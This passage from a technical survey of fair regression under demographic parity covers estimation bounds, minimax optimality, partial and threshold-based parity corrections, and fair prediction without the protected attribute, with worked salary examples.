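| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.017 |

The KS distance for a particular data set can exceed its expected value. The same inequality also gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability. With 10,000 people from each group, the KS distance is below 0.042 for at least 95% of data sets.

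The bound that averages over data sets first can also fall while the expected KS distance for the data set in use rises. If an organisation has data on 10,000 people from A and 100 from B, discarding 9,900 people from A would lower the bound from 0.02 to zero but raise the expected distance from about 0.12 to about 0.16, because A's ranks would become less precise. The only way to reduce the distance substantially is to collect data on more people from B.

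### How close they come to the best fair predictor

Chzhen and colleagues also bound the average distance between the estimate $\hat g$ and the best fair predictor $g^*$. Let $n$ be the number of labelled records, $K$ the number of groups, and $N_{\text{tot}}$ the number of records used to estimate the groups' population shares. Suppose that the base model's average absolute distance from $f^*$ is at most of order $r_n$. Then

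$$\mathbb E\,|\hat g(X,S)-g^*(X,S)|\ \lesssim\ \max\Big\{r_n,\ \ \sum_s\frac{p_s}{\sqrt{N_s}},\ \ \sqrt{\frac{K}{N_{\text{tot}}}}\Big\},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times", and the constant does not depend on the sample sizes.

The term $r_n$ is the error of the base model. For linear regression with a fixed number of features it is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and for more flexible models it usually shrinks more slowly. The sum over groups is the error from estimating the distributions of predictions, and the last term is the error from estimating the population shares. In a random sample of 10,000 unlabelled people from the running example's population, about 6,000 belong to A and 4,000 to B, and these last two terms are each about 0.014.

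Unlabelled records are often easy to collect, so an organisation can usually gather enough of them for the base model's error to dominate. No correction can remove that error in general, because in some populations $f^*$ already satisfies parity. In that case $g^*=f^*$, and estimating the best fair predictor is exactly as hard as ordinary regression.

The theorem assumes that the predictions of $f^*$ have a density in each group, and that this density stays between two positive constants over the group's range. The upper bound is needed because, where many people have nearly the same prediction, a small error in the base model can change someone's rank a lot. The lower bound is needed because a small error in rank can change the looked-up value a lot where few people have similar predictions.

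The lower limit rules out the normal distributions of the running example, whose density falls towards zero in the tails, and forces all predictions into a bounded range. One reviewer called the assumption too strong, and Chzhen and colleagues concede that it may fail in practice. They expect that a condition on the tails would be enough, with slightly more than the second moment being finite, but they have not proved this. They consider the upper limit necessary.

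An early version of the paper by Chzhen and colleagues also required the base model's error to have very thin tails at almost every combination of features. The published version needs only the average absolute error $r_n$. In a parallel result, Le Gouic and colleagues show that the distribution of their predictions converges to the barycentre as the data grow, but they give no rate. Their result requires the base model to be consistent and bounded, and not to change too abruptly with the features.

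Storing the lists raises a privacy problem, because each fair prediction is a weighted average of predictions for real people. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lists with histograms, adds random noise to them, and computes the barycentre and transport maps from the noisy histograms. The method satisfies differential privacy, meaning that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the distribution of the output. Using fewer bins always favours parity but increases the error, and with a single bin everybody gets the same prediction.

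### When correcting an ordinary model is optimal

Even when one algorithm's error has a known bound, a different algorithm might do better. To compare algorithms, statisticians fix a class of possible populations and consider each algorithm's worst-case error, which is its largest error over that class. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other algorithm has a smaller worst-case error, up to a constant factor.

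Exact parity is too strict for such a comparison. Nobody knows the distribution of features exactly, so the only predictor guaranteed to satisfy parity is one that predicts the same value for everyone. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2022) therefore requires only that, with high probability, the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions shrink at a certain rate as the data grow.

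In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of $d$ features plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. Both the weights and the average features may differ between groups. For example, men and women may have different hourly wages and also work different hours on average. The features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every group. Fukuchi and Sakuma prove that the smallest possible worst-case squared distance from $g^*$ is of order

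$$\frac{\sigma_\xi^2\,B^2\,dK}{n},$$

where $B$ is a limit on the size of the weights and on how much that size varies between groups. The upper and lower bounds agree in this respect, although the upper one has extra terms that depend on the features' averages and spread.

The factor $dK/n$ comes from fitting each group separately. Estimating $d$ weights from a group's $p_sn$ records gives a squared error of about $\sigma_\xi^2d/(p_sn)$. The overall error weights each group by $p_s$, so each group contributes about $\sigma_\xi^2d/n$ regardless of its size, and the $K$ groups together contribute about $\sigma_\xi^2dK/n$.

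The factor $B^2$ arises because the correction stretches or compresses errors along with the predictions. In the running example, it multiplies differences within group A by 0.8 and within group B by 1.6. Squared errors are therefore multiplied by 0.64 and 2.56, which average 1.6. With ten features, 10,000 records and a noise variance of 90, estimating the weights adds about 0.18 to the squared error before the correction and about 0.29 after it. Both are small compared with the 30 that parity adds.

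Correcting a difference between group averages shifts predictions without stretching them. Chzhen and Schreuder had earlier analysed a linear model in which groups differ only by a constant, and showed that fair regression in this model is no harder than ordinary regression. Fukuchi and Sakuma's lower bound likewise contains no term for differences in average features, but they do not conclude that such differences can always be corrected without making estimation harder.

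Their fairness guarantee is much looser than their accuracy result. If the features have unit variance and the weights match the running example's spreads, then with 10,000 records their bound on the Wasserstein distance between the groups is about 8,400 euros at 95% confidence, compared with an original distance of 11,200. The actual distance would usually be a few hundred euros, because under this model the corrected predictions have exactly the same spread in both groups and only the estimated averages can be slightly off.

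Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, extends the analysis beyond linear models. Suppose that somebody has already found the best ordinary regression method for a class of populations. Fukuchi asks when correcting its output gives the best fair method too. Let $\mathcal E_n$ be the smallest worst-case squared error of ordinary regression with $n$ records, and $\bar{\mathcal E}_n$ the corresponding squared distance from $g^*$ for fair regression. If each group's number of records $n_s$ is proportional to its weight, then

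$$\mathcal E_n\ \le\ \bar{\mathcal E}_n\ \le\ C\Big(L^2\sum_sp_s\,\mathcal E_{n_s}+\Big(\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big)^{-\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\Big).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because fair regression includes ordinary regression as a special case. If all groups are identical, $f^*$ is already fair, and averaging a fair method's predictors for the groups gives an ordinary regression estimate. In the right-hand bound, the sum is the error of the ordinary method and the last term is the error in estimating the transport maps. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly simple functions can approximate those maps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the number of functions to choose from grows.

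So whenever ordinary regression is the harder of the two tasks, correcting an optimal ordinary method is optimal. The theorem has several conditions:

- Outcomes lie in a bounded range, and the predictions of $f^*$ have a density in each group.
- Each transport map has a slope between $1/L$ and $L$. The running example's slopes of 0.8 and 1.6 satisfy this with $L=1.6$.
- A Poincaré-type inequality holds, which roughly rules out predictions that fall into clusters with almost nobody between them.
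- The class of populations contains no advance knowledge about how features relate to outcomes or how particular groups differ, and any mixture of two possible regression functions is also possible.

If the transport maps have $\gamma$ derivatives, the error in estimating them is of order $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$, ignoring logarithms. If the regression function also has $\gamma$ derivatives and depends on $t$ variables, the standard rate for its squared error is $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+t)}$. (Fukuchi prints this exponent without the 2 in the numerator, apparently by mistake.) Regression is harder whenever $t$ is greater than 1, because a transport map has only one input, the original prediction. With two derivatives, five variables and 10,000 records, the rates are about 0.0006 for the maps and 0.017 for the regression, ignoring constants.

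The theorem is less informative about easy regression problems. Linear regression has an error of order $1/n$, which is smaller than the error for smooth transport maps, so the upper and lower bounds no longer match. If the maps belong to a family with a fixed number of parameters, such as straight lines, $\beta=0$ and the bounds match up to a logarithm.

Neither Fukuchi's bound nor that of Chzhen and colleagues implies the other, although Fukuchi presents the result as an improvement. The bound of Chzhen and colleagues, which cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, concerns absolute distance, while Fukuchi's concerns squared distance. For maps with two derivatives, Fukuchi's term of $n^{-0.8}$ for squared distance implies only $n^{-0.4}$ for absolute distance, which is worse than $n^{-1/2}$. Conversely, an absolute distance of $n^{-1/2}$ between bounded predictions guarantees only $n^{-1/2}$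 for squared distance, which is worse than $n^{-0.8}$. Fukuchi also objects to Chzhen and colleagues' assumption of thin-tailed errors, which appears in the early version of their paper but not in the published one.

The optimality theorem also covers a different algorithm from the one based on sorting. Fukuchi trains the ordinary model on half of the labelled records and uses the other half to choose the transport maps from a restricted family of smooth functions. The constraints in this optimisation link all the groups' maps, and Fukuchi acknowledges that it may be hard to compute. An easier version that replaces the constraints with a penalty has no proven rate. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* proves separate rates for predictors allowed to keep part of the gap between groups.

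### Shifted populations, small groups and wrong records

All these bounds assume that, within each group, new people come from the same distribution as the people on the lists. Suppose that B's average base prediction rises from 40 to 43 after an organisation has built very long lists. The old correction then gives B an average of 50.8 and leaves A at 46, and the KS distance rises from nearly zero to 0.24. Rebuilding the lists from recent applicants restores parity without any new outcome data. If the relation between features and outcomes has also changed, the organisation has to retrain the base model, which requires new outcome data.

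If only the groups' population shares change, the harm is smaller. The predictor still satisfies parity but loses some accuracy because the weights in the average are out of date.

For small groups the bounds still hold but guarantee little. A KS distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound $6/\sqrt{N+1}$ is uninformative until the smaller group's sample exceeds 35 people. With 20 people from one group and a very large sample from the other, the expected KS distance is about 0.25. Some cut-off would then typically produce acceptance rates about 25 percentage points apart, even if the organisation applied the correction properly. A small group's value list also affects everyone else, since its values enter every prediction in proportion to the group's share.

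The bounds do not cover errors in the protected attribute, because the algorithm equalises the groups as recorded. Suppose the records wrongly place a member of A in B, and this person's base prediction is 50, the average for A. In B a prediction of 50 has rank 0.98, so this person gets 62 instead of 46. If such mistakes are common, the recorded groups can satisfy parity while the actual groups do not. Longer lists match the recorded groups more precisely but do not remove this discrepancy.

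## Reducing the gap only in part

In the running example, with $N(50,10^2)$ for group A (60% of the population) and $N(40,5^2)$ for group B, exact parity adds 30 to the expected squared error. An organisation may accept some difference between the groups in return for better predictions. It then has to choose how to measure the remaining difference, and that choice determines whose predictions change.

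### Keeping a fraction of the original unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness of a predictor $f$ as the weighted squared distance from its groups' prediction distributions $\nu_{f|s}$ to their barycentre:

$$\mathcal U(f)=\min_\nu\sum_s p_s\,W_2^2(\nu_{f|s},\nu).$$

This is also the mean squared distance from $f$ to the nearest fair predictor, so for $f^*$ it is the full price of 30. Chzhen and Schreuder look for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most $\alpha\,\mathcal U(f^*)$, where the organisation picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the groups' $f^*$ distributions have no atoms, the answer is

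$$f_\alpha=\sqrt\alpha\,f^*+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,g^*,$$

and its squared error exceeds that of $f^*$ by $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times the full price.

With $\alpha=0.25$, each prediction moves halfway from its original value to the fair one. At rank 0.84, the pair's predictions change from 60 and 45 to 57 and 49.5. A's predictions now follow $N(48,9^2)$ and B's follow $N(43,6.5^2)$. This removes 75% of the unfairness and adds only 7.5 to the squared error.

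Unfairness is a squared quantity, so the 75% reduction means that the gap in euros at every rank has only halved.

| Unfairness kept ($\alpha$) | Share of each gap kept | $W_2$ between the groups | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.1 | 24.3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 30 |

Removing the first half of the unfairness accounts for less than 9% of the increase in error that comes with removing all of it, while removing the last hundredth accounts for 19%, or 5.7 units.

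The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square distance from $f^*$ to $g^*$, about 5.5 here. If a predictor $f$ has unfairness at most $\alpha D^2$, some fair predictor lies within $\sqrt\alpha D$ of $f$. Every fair predictor is at least $D$ from $f^*$, so $f$ is at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)D$ from $f^*$. The added error is the square of the distance from $f^*$ to $f$, so it is at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2D^2$. The predictor $f_\alpha$ attains this bound because it lies on the straight line from $f^*$ to $g^*$, exactly $(1-\sqrt\alpha)D$ from $f^*$ and $\sqrt\alpha D$ from $g^*$. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a more general version for points in any metric space that has barycentres. The optimal way to bring the points closer together is to move each the same fraction of the way along a shortest path to their barycentre.

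No predictor can therefore be more accurate than $f_\alpha$ without being less fair, or fairer without being less accurate. As $\alpha$ varies, these predictors form a Pareto frontier, which an organisation can draw in full once it has estimated a single number, $\mathcal U(f^*)$. Some methods instead minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the unfairness. They produce the same predictors, with $\alpha=(1+\lambda)^{-2}$, so $\lambda=1$ gives the halfway correction.

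Partial correction preserves the order within each group and the overall average, but it loses the calibration that both $f^*$ and $g^*$ have. In the example, people with a halfway prediction of 57 earn about 58.8 on average, because most of them are members of A whose predictions came down from 60.

### What more data cannot remove

An organisation that has to estimate $f^*$ makes statistical errors as well. Chzhen and Schreuder consider every method that reliably keeps its unfairness below $\alpha\,\mathcal U(f^*)$ and prove a lower bound on its worst-case squared distance from $f^*$. Up to a constant factor, that distance is at least

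$$\max\big\{\delta_n,\ (1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,\mathcal U(f^*)\big\},$$

where $\delta_n$ is the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve with $n$ records and no fairness requirement. More data shrink $\delta_n$ but leave the other term as it is.

The bound is tight in the earlier linear model, where the groups differ only by a constant. With $d$ features, $K$ groups, $n$ records and noise variance $\sigma^2$, $\delta_n$ is of order $\sigma^2(d+K)/n$. For ten features, two groups, 10,000 records and a noise variance of 90, that is about 0.1, so a fairness term of 7.5 would be much larger.

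The method that attains the bound fits the model by least squares and then pulls the groups' constants towards their weighted average. It must pull slightly harder than the formula for $f_\alpha$ suggests, because $\mathcal U(f^*)$ can only be estimated. For example, if the square root of the estimated unfairness is 5, with a margin of error of 0.5, the method keeps 45% of each difference instead of 50%. If the margin exceeds the square root, the method imposes exact parity. Calculating the margin requires the noise variance or an upper bound on it. Chzhen and Schreuder also give a correction for arbitrary models, but it is not known whether that correction is optimal.

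### A tolerance in euros

A relative target allows a larger remaining gap where the original gap is larger. With $\alpha=0.25$, a firm whose groups are 20,000 euros apart may keep a gap of 10,000, while a firm that starts at 2,000 must reduce it to 1,000. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong instead set an absolute tolerance $\varepsilon$ and require the distance between every pair of groups to be within it. They measure distance by $W_1$ (the average gap), $W_2$ or $W_\infty$ (the largest gap at any rank).

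For two groups under squared error, all three have explicit solutions. Sorting each group's new predictions into the original order never raises the squared error or the distance between the groups, so we can work with quantile functions. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the original ones, with weighted average $Q^*=p_1Q_1+p_2Q_2$ and gap $\Delta=Q_1-Q_2$. Let $\tilde Q_1$ and $\tilde Q_2$ be the new ones, with weighted average $\tilde Q$ and gap $\tilde\Delta$. Multiplying out the squares at any rank gives

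$$p_1(Q_1-\tilde Q_1)^2+p_2(Q_2-\tilde Q_2)^2=(Q^*-\tilde Q)^2+p_1p_2(\Delta-\tilde\Delta)^2.$$

The tolerance restricts only the gap, so changing the average would add error without making the predictions any fairer. The best solution therefore keeps $\tilde Q=Q^*$ and so satisfies rank-wise balance. We then need only find the permitted gap function $\tilde\Delta$ closest to $\Delta$ in squared distance. The new predictions are $Q^*+p_2\tilde\Delta$ in group 1 and $Q^*-p_1\tilde\Delta$ in group 2.

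**Limiting $W_2$ shrinks the gap.** The permitted functions form a ball around zero, and the closest point of a ball lies on the line towards its centre, so the limit multiplies every gap by $\varepsilon/W_2$, where $W_2$ is the original distance. With two groups, the solution is again $f_\alpha$, with $\sqrt\alpha=\varepsilon/W_2$.

**Limiting $W_1$ soft-thresholds the gap.** Each euro of gap counts equally towards the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at every rank, but each further euro removed at a given rank adds more squared error than the last. The plan with the least squared error therefore takes the same amount $c$ off every gap larger than $c$ and closes the smaller gaps completely. The value of $c$ is the one that brings the average gap down to $\varepsilon$.

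A $W_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ applies to the gap at each rank separately, so gaps up to $\varepsilon$ stay the same and larger ones shrink to $\varepsilon$.

In the running example the gap is $10+5z$, where $z$ is the standard normal score of the rank. To compare the three rules on equal terms, we can choose tolerances that each add 7.5 to the squared error. The tolerances are about 4.6 for $W_1$ (which makes $c$ about 6), 5.6 for $W_2$ and 6.8 for $W_\infty$.

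| Within-group rank | Original gap | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 0.84 | 15 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 14.0 | 10 | 6.8 |

The $W_1$ rule produces exact parity for about a fifth of the ranks, nearly all of them at the bottom, and leaves large gaps at the top. The $W_\infty$ rule leaves the gap unchanged for the lowest-ranked quarter, except for a tiny fraction at the very bottom, but it keeps any two people of equal rank within 6,800 euros of each other.

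The new functions must also be valid quantile functions, which never decrease. Suppose that between two ranks $Q_1$ rises by $a$ and $Q_2$ by $b$. Under all three rules, the gap changes by $k(a-b)$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1. The new prediction in group 1 therefore rises by $(p_1+p_2k)a+p_2(1-k)b$, which cannot be negative, and the same holds for group 2.

With more than two groups, a pairwise tolerance and a relative target lead to different predictors. Take the three simulated groups described earlier, with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% and average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5. Their distributions have the same shape, so the gap between any two groups is the same at every rank and all three distances agree. A tolerance of 2 requires all groups to fit into an interval of width 2 at each rank. For the averages, the interval that increases the squared error least runs from 2.43 to 4.43. The outer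 groups move to its ends and the middle group stays at 3, which adds 0.57 to the squared error. The relative rule with $\alpha=0.25$ also reduces the largest gap to 2, but it moves all three groups halfway to the overall average of 3.6 and adds 0.61.

For $W_\infty$, the interval method works in general, with a separate interval at each rank. For $W_1$ and $W_2$, all ranks share one allowance, and Wang, Zhang and Wong compute the solution numerically. Their algorithm repeatedly takes a step that lowers the error, then moves to the nearest set of curves that meets every tolerance.

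### Everyone moves a little, or some people reach parity

Generali Lince and colleagues use a penalty instead of a limit, minimising squared error plus $\lambda$ times a measure of unfairness. They compare two measures. When the model may use the protected attribute, these are the squared Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance between the groups' predictions. The Wasserstein penalty again gives $f_\alpha$, so every prediction moves the same fraction of the way towards $g^*$.

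Total variation behaves differently because it counts how many people lack an exact counterpart in the other group and ignores how far away the nearest one is. Bringing two predictions closer together gains nothing unless they become equal. The solution pairs members of the two groups so as to minimise the average of

$$\min\{\lambda,\ p_1p_2(h_1-h_2)^2\},$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the original predictions in a pair. The second quantity is the cost of giving both people their weighted average. If it is below $\lambda$, they get that average. Otherwise both keep their original predictions.

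For example, one group of three people might have predicted salaries of 31, 42 and 70 thousand euros, and another group 29, 38 and 50 thousand. Moving each pair of equal rank to its midpoint would give average squared changes of 1, 4 and 100. With $\lambda=25$, the lowest pair both get 30, the middle pair both get 40, and the top pair stay at 70 and 50. The average squared change over all three pairs is 1.7. With the same average squared change, the Wasserstein penalty reduces the three gaps from 2, 4 and 20 to about 1.6, 3.1 and 15.6. No pair reaches parity, but the largest gap falls by more than 4,000 euros.

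The total variation penalty does not always match people of equal rank. If the highest salary in the second group were 44 instead of 50, merging it with the salary of 42 in the first group would require smaller changes. Both would become 43, and the salary of 38, which has the same rank as the 42, would stay at 38.

Generali Lince and colleagues name the two penalties after positions in political philosophy. They call the Wasserstein penalty egalitarian because it treats inequality as a burden for the whole population to share. They call total variation sufficientarian because it produces equality for as many people as is feasible and leaves full disparity for the rest. The second label fits loosely, since sufficientarians ask whether each person has enough, and this penalty does not depend on how low anyone's prediction is. It helps the pairs who were already close but not those furthest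 apart, which is the reverse of clipping under $W_\infty$. In the experiments, which also cover models that are not allowed to use the attribute, the Wasserstein penalty gave the better trade-off even when disparity was measured by total variation.

### Parity at chosen cut-offs

Sometimes only a few points of the distribution matter. Under European and British pay rules, employers report medians and quartiles, and US lending audits compare approval rates at the lender's cut-off. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) therefore impose parity only at chosen thresholds $z_1,\dots,z_M$. In every group, a prescribed share $\ell_m$ of predictions must lie at or below $z_m$.

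They restrict predictions to a grid of $K$ values and show that the most accurate predictor gives each person the grid value $y$ that minimises

$$p_s\,(y-f^*(x,s))^2+\sum_m\lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The number $\lambda_{s,m}$ is a penalty, or a reward if negative, on members of group $s$ whose prediction is at or below $z_m$. Its values are set so that the share of each group at or below each threshold satisfies the fairness constraint. A prediction near a threshold moves across it if the move increases the error by less than the penalty avoided or the reward gained. All other predictions keep their original values, rounded to the grid.

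Suppose a landlord accepts people with a predicted salary above 50, and 30% of each group should qualify. In the running example, 50% of A and 2% of B originally qualify. The predictor lowers predictions between 50 and 55.2 in A to 50, and raises predictions between 42.6 and 50 in B to just above 50. All other predictions stay the same. The charge in B is about 21.8, which is $0.4\times7.4^2$, the weighted squared change when a prediction rises from 42.6 to 50. Parity at this cut-off adds 3.9 to the squared error, compared with 30 for full parity. But two members of B whose original predictions were 42.5 and 42.7 now have predictions more than 7,000 euros apart.

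If the landlord requires equal shares but does not set their size, the best size is the one that gives the most accurate predictions. Charpentier and colleagues also cover this case. In the landlord's example the best share is 28%, with almost the same loss of accuracy. Adding thresholds makes the requirement stricter, and with a threshold at every grid point it becomes full parity.

To estimate the predictor, they train a base model on labelled records and compute the charges from $N$ unlabelled ones. Whatever the base model, the expected violation at the worst threshold is at most of order

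$$\sqrt{\frac1N}+\frac{K^2}{N}.$$

A coarse grid reduces accuracy, though. If outcomes lie between $-R$ and $R$, the loss is at most of order $R^2/K$. Charpentier and colleagues suggest $K=N^{1/3}$ as a compromise, which gives about 22 grid points for 10,000 unlabelled records. Their simulations used 201 grid points and 4,000 people. Even if all 4,000 had been used to compute the charges, $K^2/N$ would be about 10, so the guarantee is uninformative for their experiments.

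In those simulations, group B's outcomes were higher by 15 plus a term that varied with one of the features. Constraints at the three quartiles reduced the differences between the groups at those points and added less error than full parity did. The result depended on which group's quartiles served as the targets, since forcing one group to match the other's quartiles could raise the error considerably. The same pattern appeared in crime data from US communities.

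### Parity above a threshold

A hospital that gives intensive monitoring to high-risk patients may want parity among everyone with a high predicted risk, not only at one cut-off. In *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) require the distribution functions of the groups' predictions to be equal at every value from a threshold $\tau$ upwards, so the same share $q$ of each group has a prediction at or below $\tau$.

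The best predictor again depends only on a person's group and within-group rank $u$:

$$\tilde Q_s(u)=\begin{cases}\min\{\tau,\,Q_s(u)\} & u\le q,\\ \max\{\tau,\,Q^*(u)\} & u>q.\end{cases}$$

People in the top part get the barycentre prediction, and the rest keep their original prediction, capped at $\tau$. With $\tau=50$ and $q=0.7$, the top 30% of each group get the prediction $46+8z$. Everyone in A between ranks 0.5 and 0.7, a fifth of the group, gets exactly 50. Nobody in B has a prediction between 42.6 and 50.2. Le Nhat and colleagues observed the same kind of pile-up and empty interval in their simulations.

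No best predictor exists if the barycentre prediction at rank $q$ lies below $\tau$. With $q=0.5$, for example, half of each group must be above 50, but the barycentre's median is 46. People just above the median need predictions greater than 50 but as close to it as possible, and there is no smallest number above 50. Le Nhat and colleagues place them a tiny distance $\xi$ above the threshold, which raises the squared error by an amount of order $\xi$.

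With $q=0.7$, tail parity adds 19.5 to the squared error, almost two-thirds of the 30 that full parity adds. Confining the correction to the top 30% of ranks avoids little of the added error here because the groups differ most there. Those ranks account for 18.4 of the 30, while the bottom 30% account for 1.7.

Le Nhat and colleagues also consider choosing $q$ to minimise the error. In the example, the best value is about 0.82, which lowers the error to 17.9. With this value, 18% of each group lie above 50, compared with 31% of the whole population before the correction. Lowering members of A to 50 often adds less error than raising members of B above it, so the method achieves parity partly by moving people out of the tail. If people in the tail receive a benefit, such as housing aid, the organisation providing it should probably set the share itself.

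Their estimator uses sorted lists, as the method for full parity does, and needs no grid. For any population and any base model, the expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance restricted to values from $\tau$ upwards is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{p_{\min}N}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest group's population share. The share below the threshold is similarly close to $q$ in each group. Guaranteeing that the estimator is close to the best predictor requires stronger assumptions, similar to those described earlier for full parity.

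They tested the method with random forests on law students' grades, crime rates in US communities, and house prices in California, where the groups were northern and southern districts. In each data set, lowering the threshold increased the squared error and reduced the overall distance between the groups. The results ranged from those of the original forest to those of the full barycentre correction.

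### Who passes a cut-off after each correction

The table gives the percentages of A and B whose predictions exceed three cut-offs in the running example.

| Predictor | Added squared error | Above 45 (A, B) | Above 50 (A, B) | Above 55 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original $f^*$ | 0 | 69, 16 | 50, 2 | 31, 0.1 |
| $W_1$ within 4.6 | 7.5 | 60, 39 | 41, 10 | 23, 1 |
| $W_2$ within 5.6 ($\alpha=0.25$) | 7.5 | 63, 38 | 41, 14 | 22, 3 |
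| $W_\infty$ within 6.8 | 7.5 | 68, 35 | 44, 16 | 22, 5 |
| Parity at 50 only | 3.9 | 69, 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 0.1 |
| Parity from 50 upwards | 19.5 | 69, 30 | 30, 30 | 13, 13 |
| Exact parity $g^*$ | 30 | 55, 55 | 31, 31 | 13, 13 |

For the same loss of accuracy, the three Wasserstein tolerances give similar acceptance rates at a cut-off of 50, and all leave a difference of more than 25 percentage points between the groups. An organisation that knows it will keep its cut-off at 50 can remove that difference with about half the loss of accuracy by imposing parity only at that point.

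This compromise works only while the cut-off stays the same. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and they recommend publishing the thresholds and testing alternatives. In the example, an auditor who checked only at 50 would find no difference between the groups. If the landlord then raised the cut-off to 55, 30% of A would still qualify, but only about 0.1% of B would.

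## Prediction without access to the protected attribute

A correction based on within-group ranks requires knowing each person's group. In the running example, it turns an ordinary prediction of 50 into 46 for a member of A and 62 for a member of B, but an unaware model has to give both people the same prediction. The unaware model starts from $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the average outcome among everyone with features $x$, regardless of group.

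The barycentre still gives a lower bound on the accuracy lost, but an unaware predictor generally cannot reach it. In the earlier example of five districts, the best fair unaware predictor adds 56.4 to the squared error. If both groups earn the same on average within each district, a model with access to the group and random tie-breaking would add only 17.8.

### Matching people on two numbers

Divol and Gaucher found the most accurate fair predictor for the unaware setting with two groups. It depends on a person's features only through the ordinary prediction $f^*(x)$ and the signed group density $\Delta(x)$, which is positive where group 1 is over-represented and negative where group 2 is. People whose features are equally common in both groups have $\Delta(x)=0$ and keep their ordinary prediction. For everyone else, parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution under $\mu^+$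 and $\mu^-$, the positive and negative parts of the difference between the groups' feature distributions.

Parity concerns the imbalance between the groups, while squared error counts people. North, for example, has an imbalance of 0.20 but holds 22% of the population, so each unit of imbalance there involves 1.1 units of population. In general the ratio is $1/|\Delta(x)|$. Changing the prediction from $f^*(x)$ to $y$ therefore costs, per unit of imbalance,

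$$c(x,y)=\frac{(f^*(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

The task is to find the common distribution to which $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ can move at the lowest total transport cost. This is again a barycentre problem, but each starting point is now a pair of numbers, $f^*(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$, and each destination is a single number.

Divol and Gaucher simplify the problem by matching $\mu^+$ directly with $\mu^-$. Take a point in $\mu^+$ with ordinary prediction $h_1$ and density $d_1$, and match it with a point in $\mu^-$ with values $h_2$ and $d_2$. Both must get the same prediction $y$, and the best $y$ minimises

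$$\frac{(h_1-y)^2}{|d_1|}+\frac{(h_2-y)^2}{|d_2|}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(y-h_1)/|d_1|+(y-h_2)/|d_2|=0$, and so

$$y=\frac{|d_2|h_1+|d_1|h_2}{|d_1|+|d_2|}.$$

Substituting this value gives the cost of the match, $(h_1-h_2)^2/(|d_1|+|d_2|)$. The remaining problem is to choose the matches with the lowest total cost.

North has an average salary of 60 (in thousands of euros) and a density of about 0.91, and South has 40 and about $-1.11$. Their common prediction is

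$$\frac{1.11\times60+0.91\times40}{1.11+0.91}=51,$$

which is also the average salary of the two districts' combined population. The match costs $400/2.02=198$ per unit of imbalance. The imbalance is 0.20, so it adds 39.6 to the squared error.

Matching by rank is no longer always optimal, because the densities matter too. Suppose a model predicts salaries from occupation. Group 1 again makes up 60% of the population, and exactly 60% of the 12% of people who work in other occupations.

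| Occupation | Share of population | Members of group 1 | $\Delta$ | Ordinary prediction | Best fair prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4% | 84% | +1.0 | 60 | 32.7 |
| Technicians | 40% | 62.4% | +0.1 | 50 | 49.1 |
| Nurses | 4% | 36% | −1.0 | 40 | 49.1 |
| Clerks | 40% | 57.6% | −0.1 | 30 | 32.7 |

Each of these occupations has an imbalance of 0.04. Matching by rank would pair pilots with nurses and technicians with clerks, which adds 88 to the squared error because it shifts the predictions for 80% of the population by 10. Pairing pilots with clerks and technicians with nurses adds only 36. The predictions for the two large occupations then hardly change, while the prediction for pilots drops from 60 to 32.7.

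### Assumptions and special cases

A person may have several counterparts in the best matching, and the prediction would be undefined if they gave different common values. Divol and Gaucher rule this out with a dual form of the transport problem, which assigns a number, called a potential, to every point $(h,d)$. At the best matching, the slope of the potential in $h$ equals the slope of the matching cost, $2(h_1-h_2)/(|d_1|+|d_2|)$. The common value equals $h_1$ minus $|d_1|$ times half that slope, so it depends only on the person's own $h_1$ and $d_1$.

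The argument works only if the slope exists for almost everyone. Divol and Gaucher therefore assume that outcomes have a finite second moment and that neither $\mu^+$ nor $\mu^-$ puts positive mass on any curve with a single value of $f^*$ for each value of $\Delta$. The second assumption holds if the pair $(f^*,\Delta)$ has a density. It fails for a model with one feature if $\Delta$ rises steadily with that feature, as in Generali Lince and colleagues' illustrative simulation. The condition is sufficient for a solution to exist, but not necessary. The occupations also violate it, but their imbalances match exactly.

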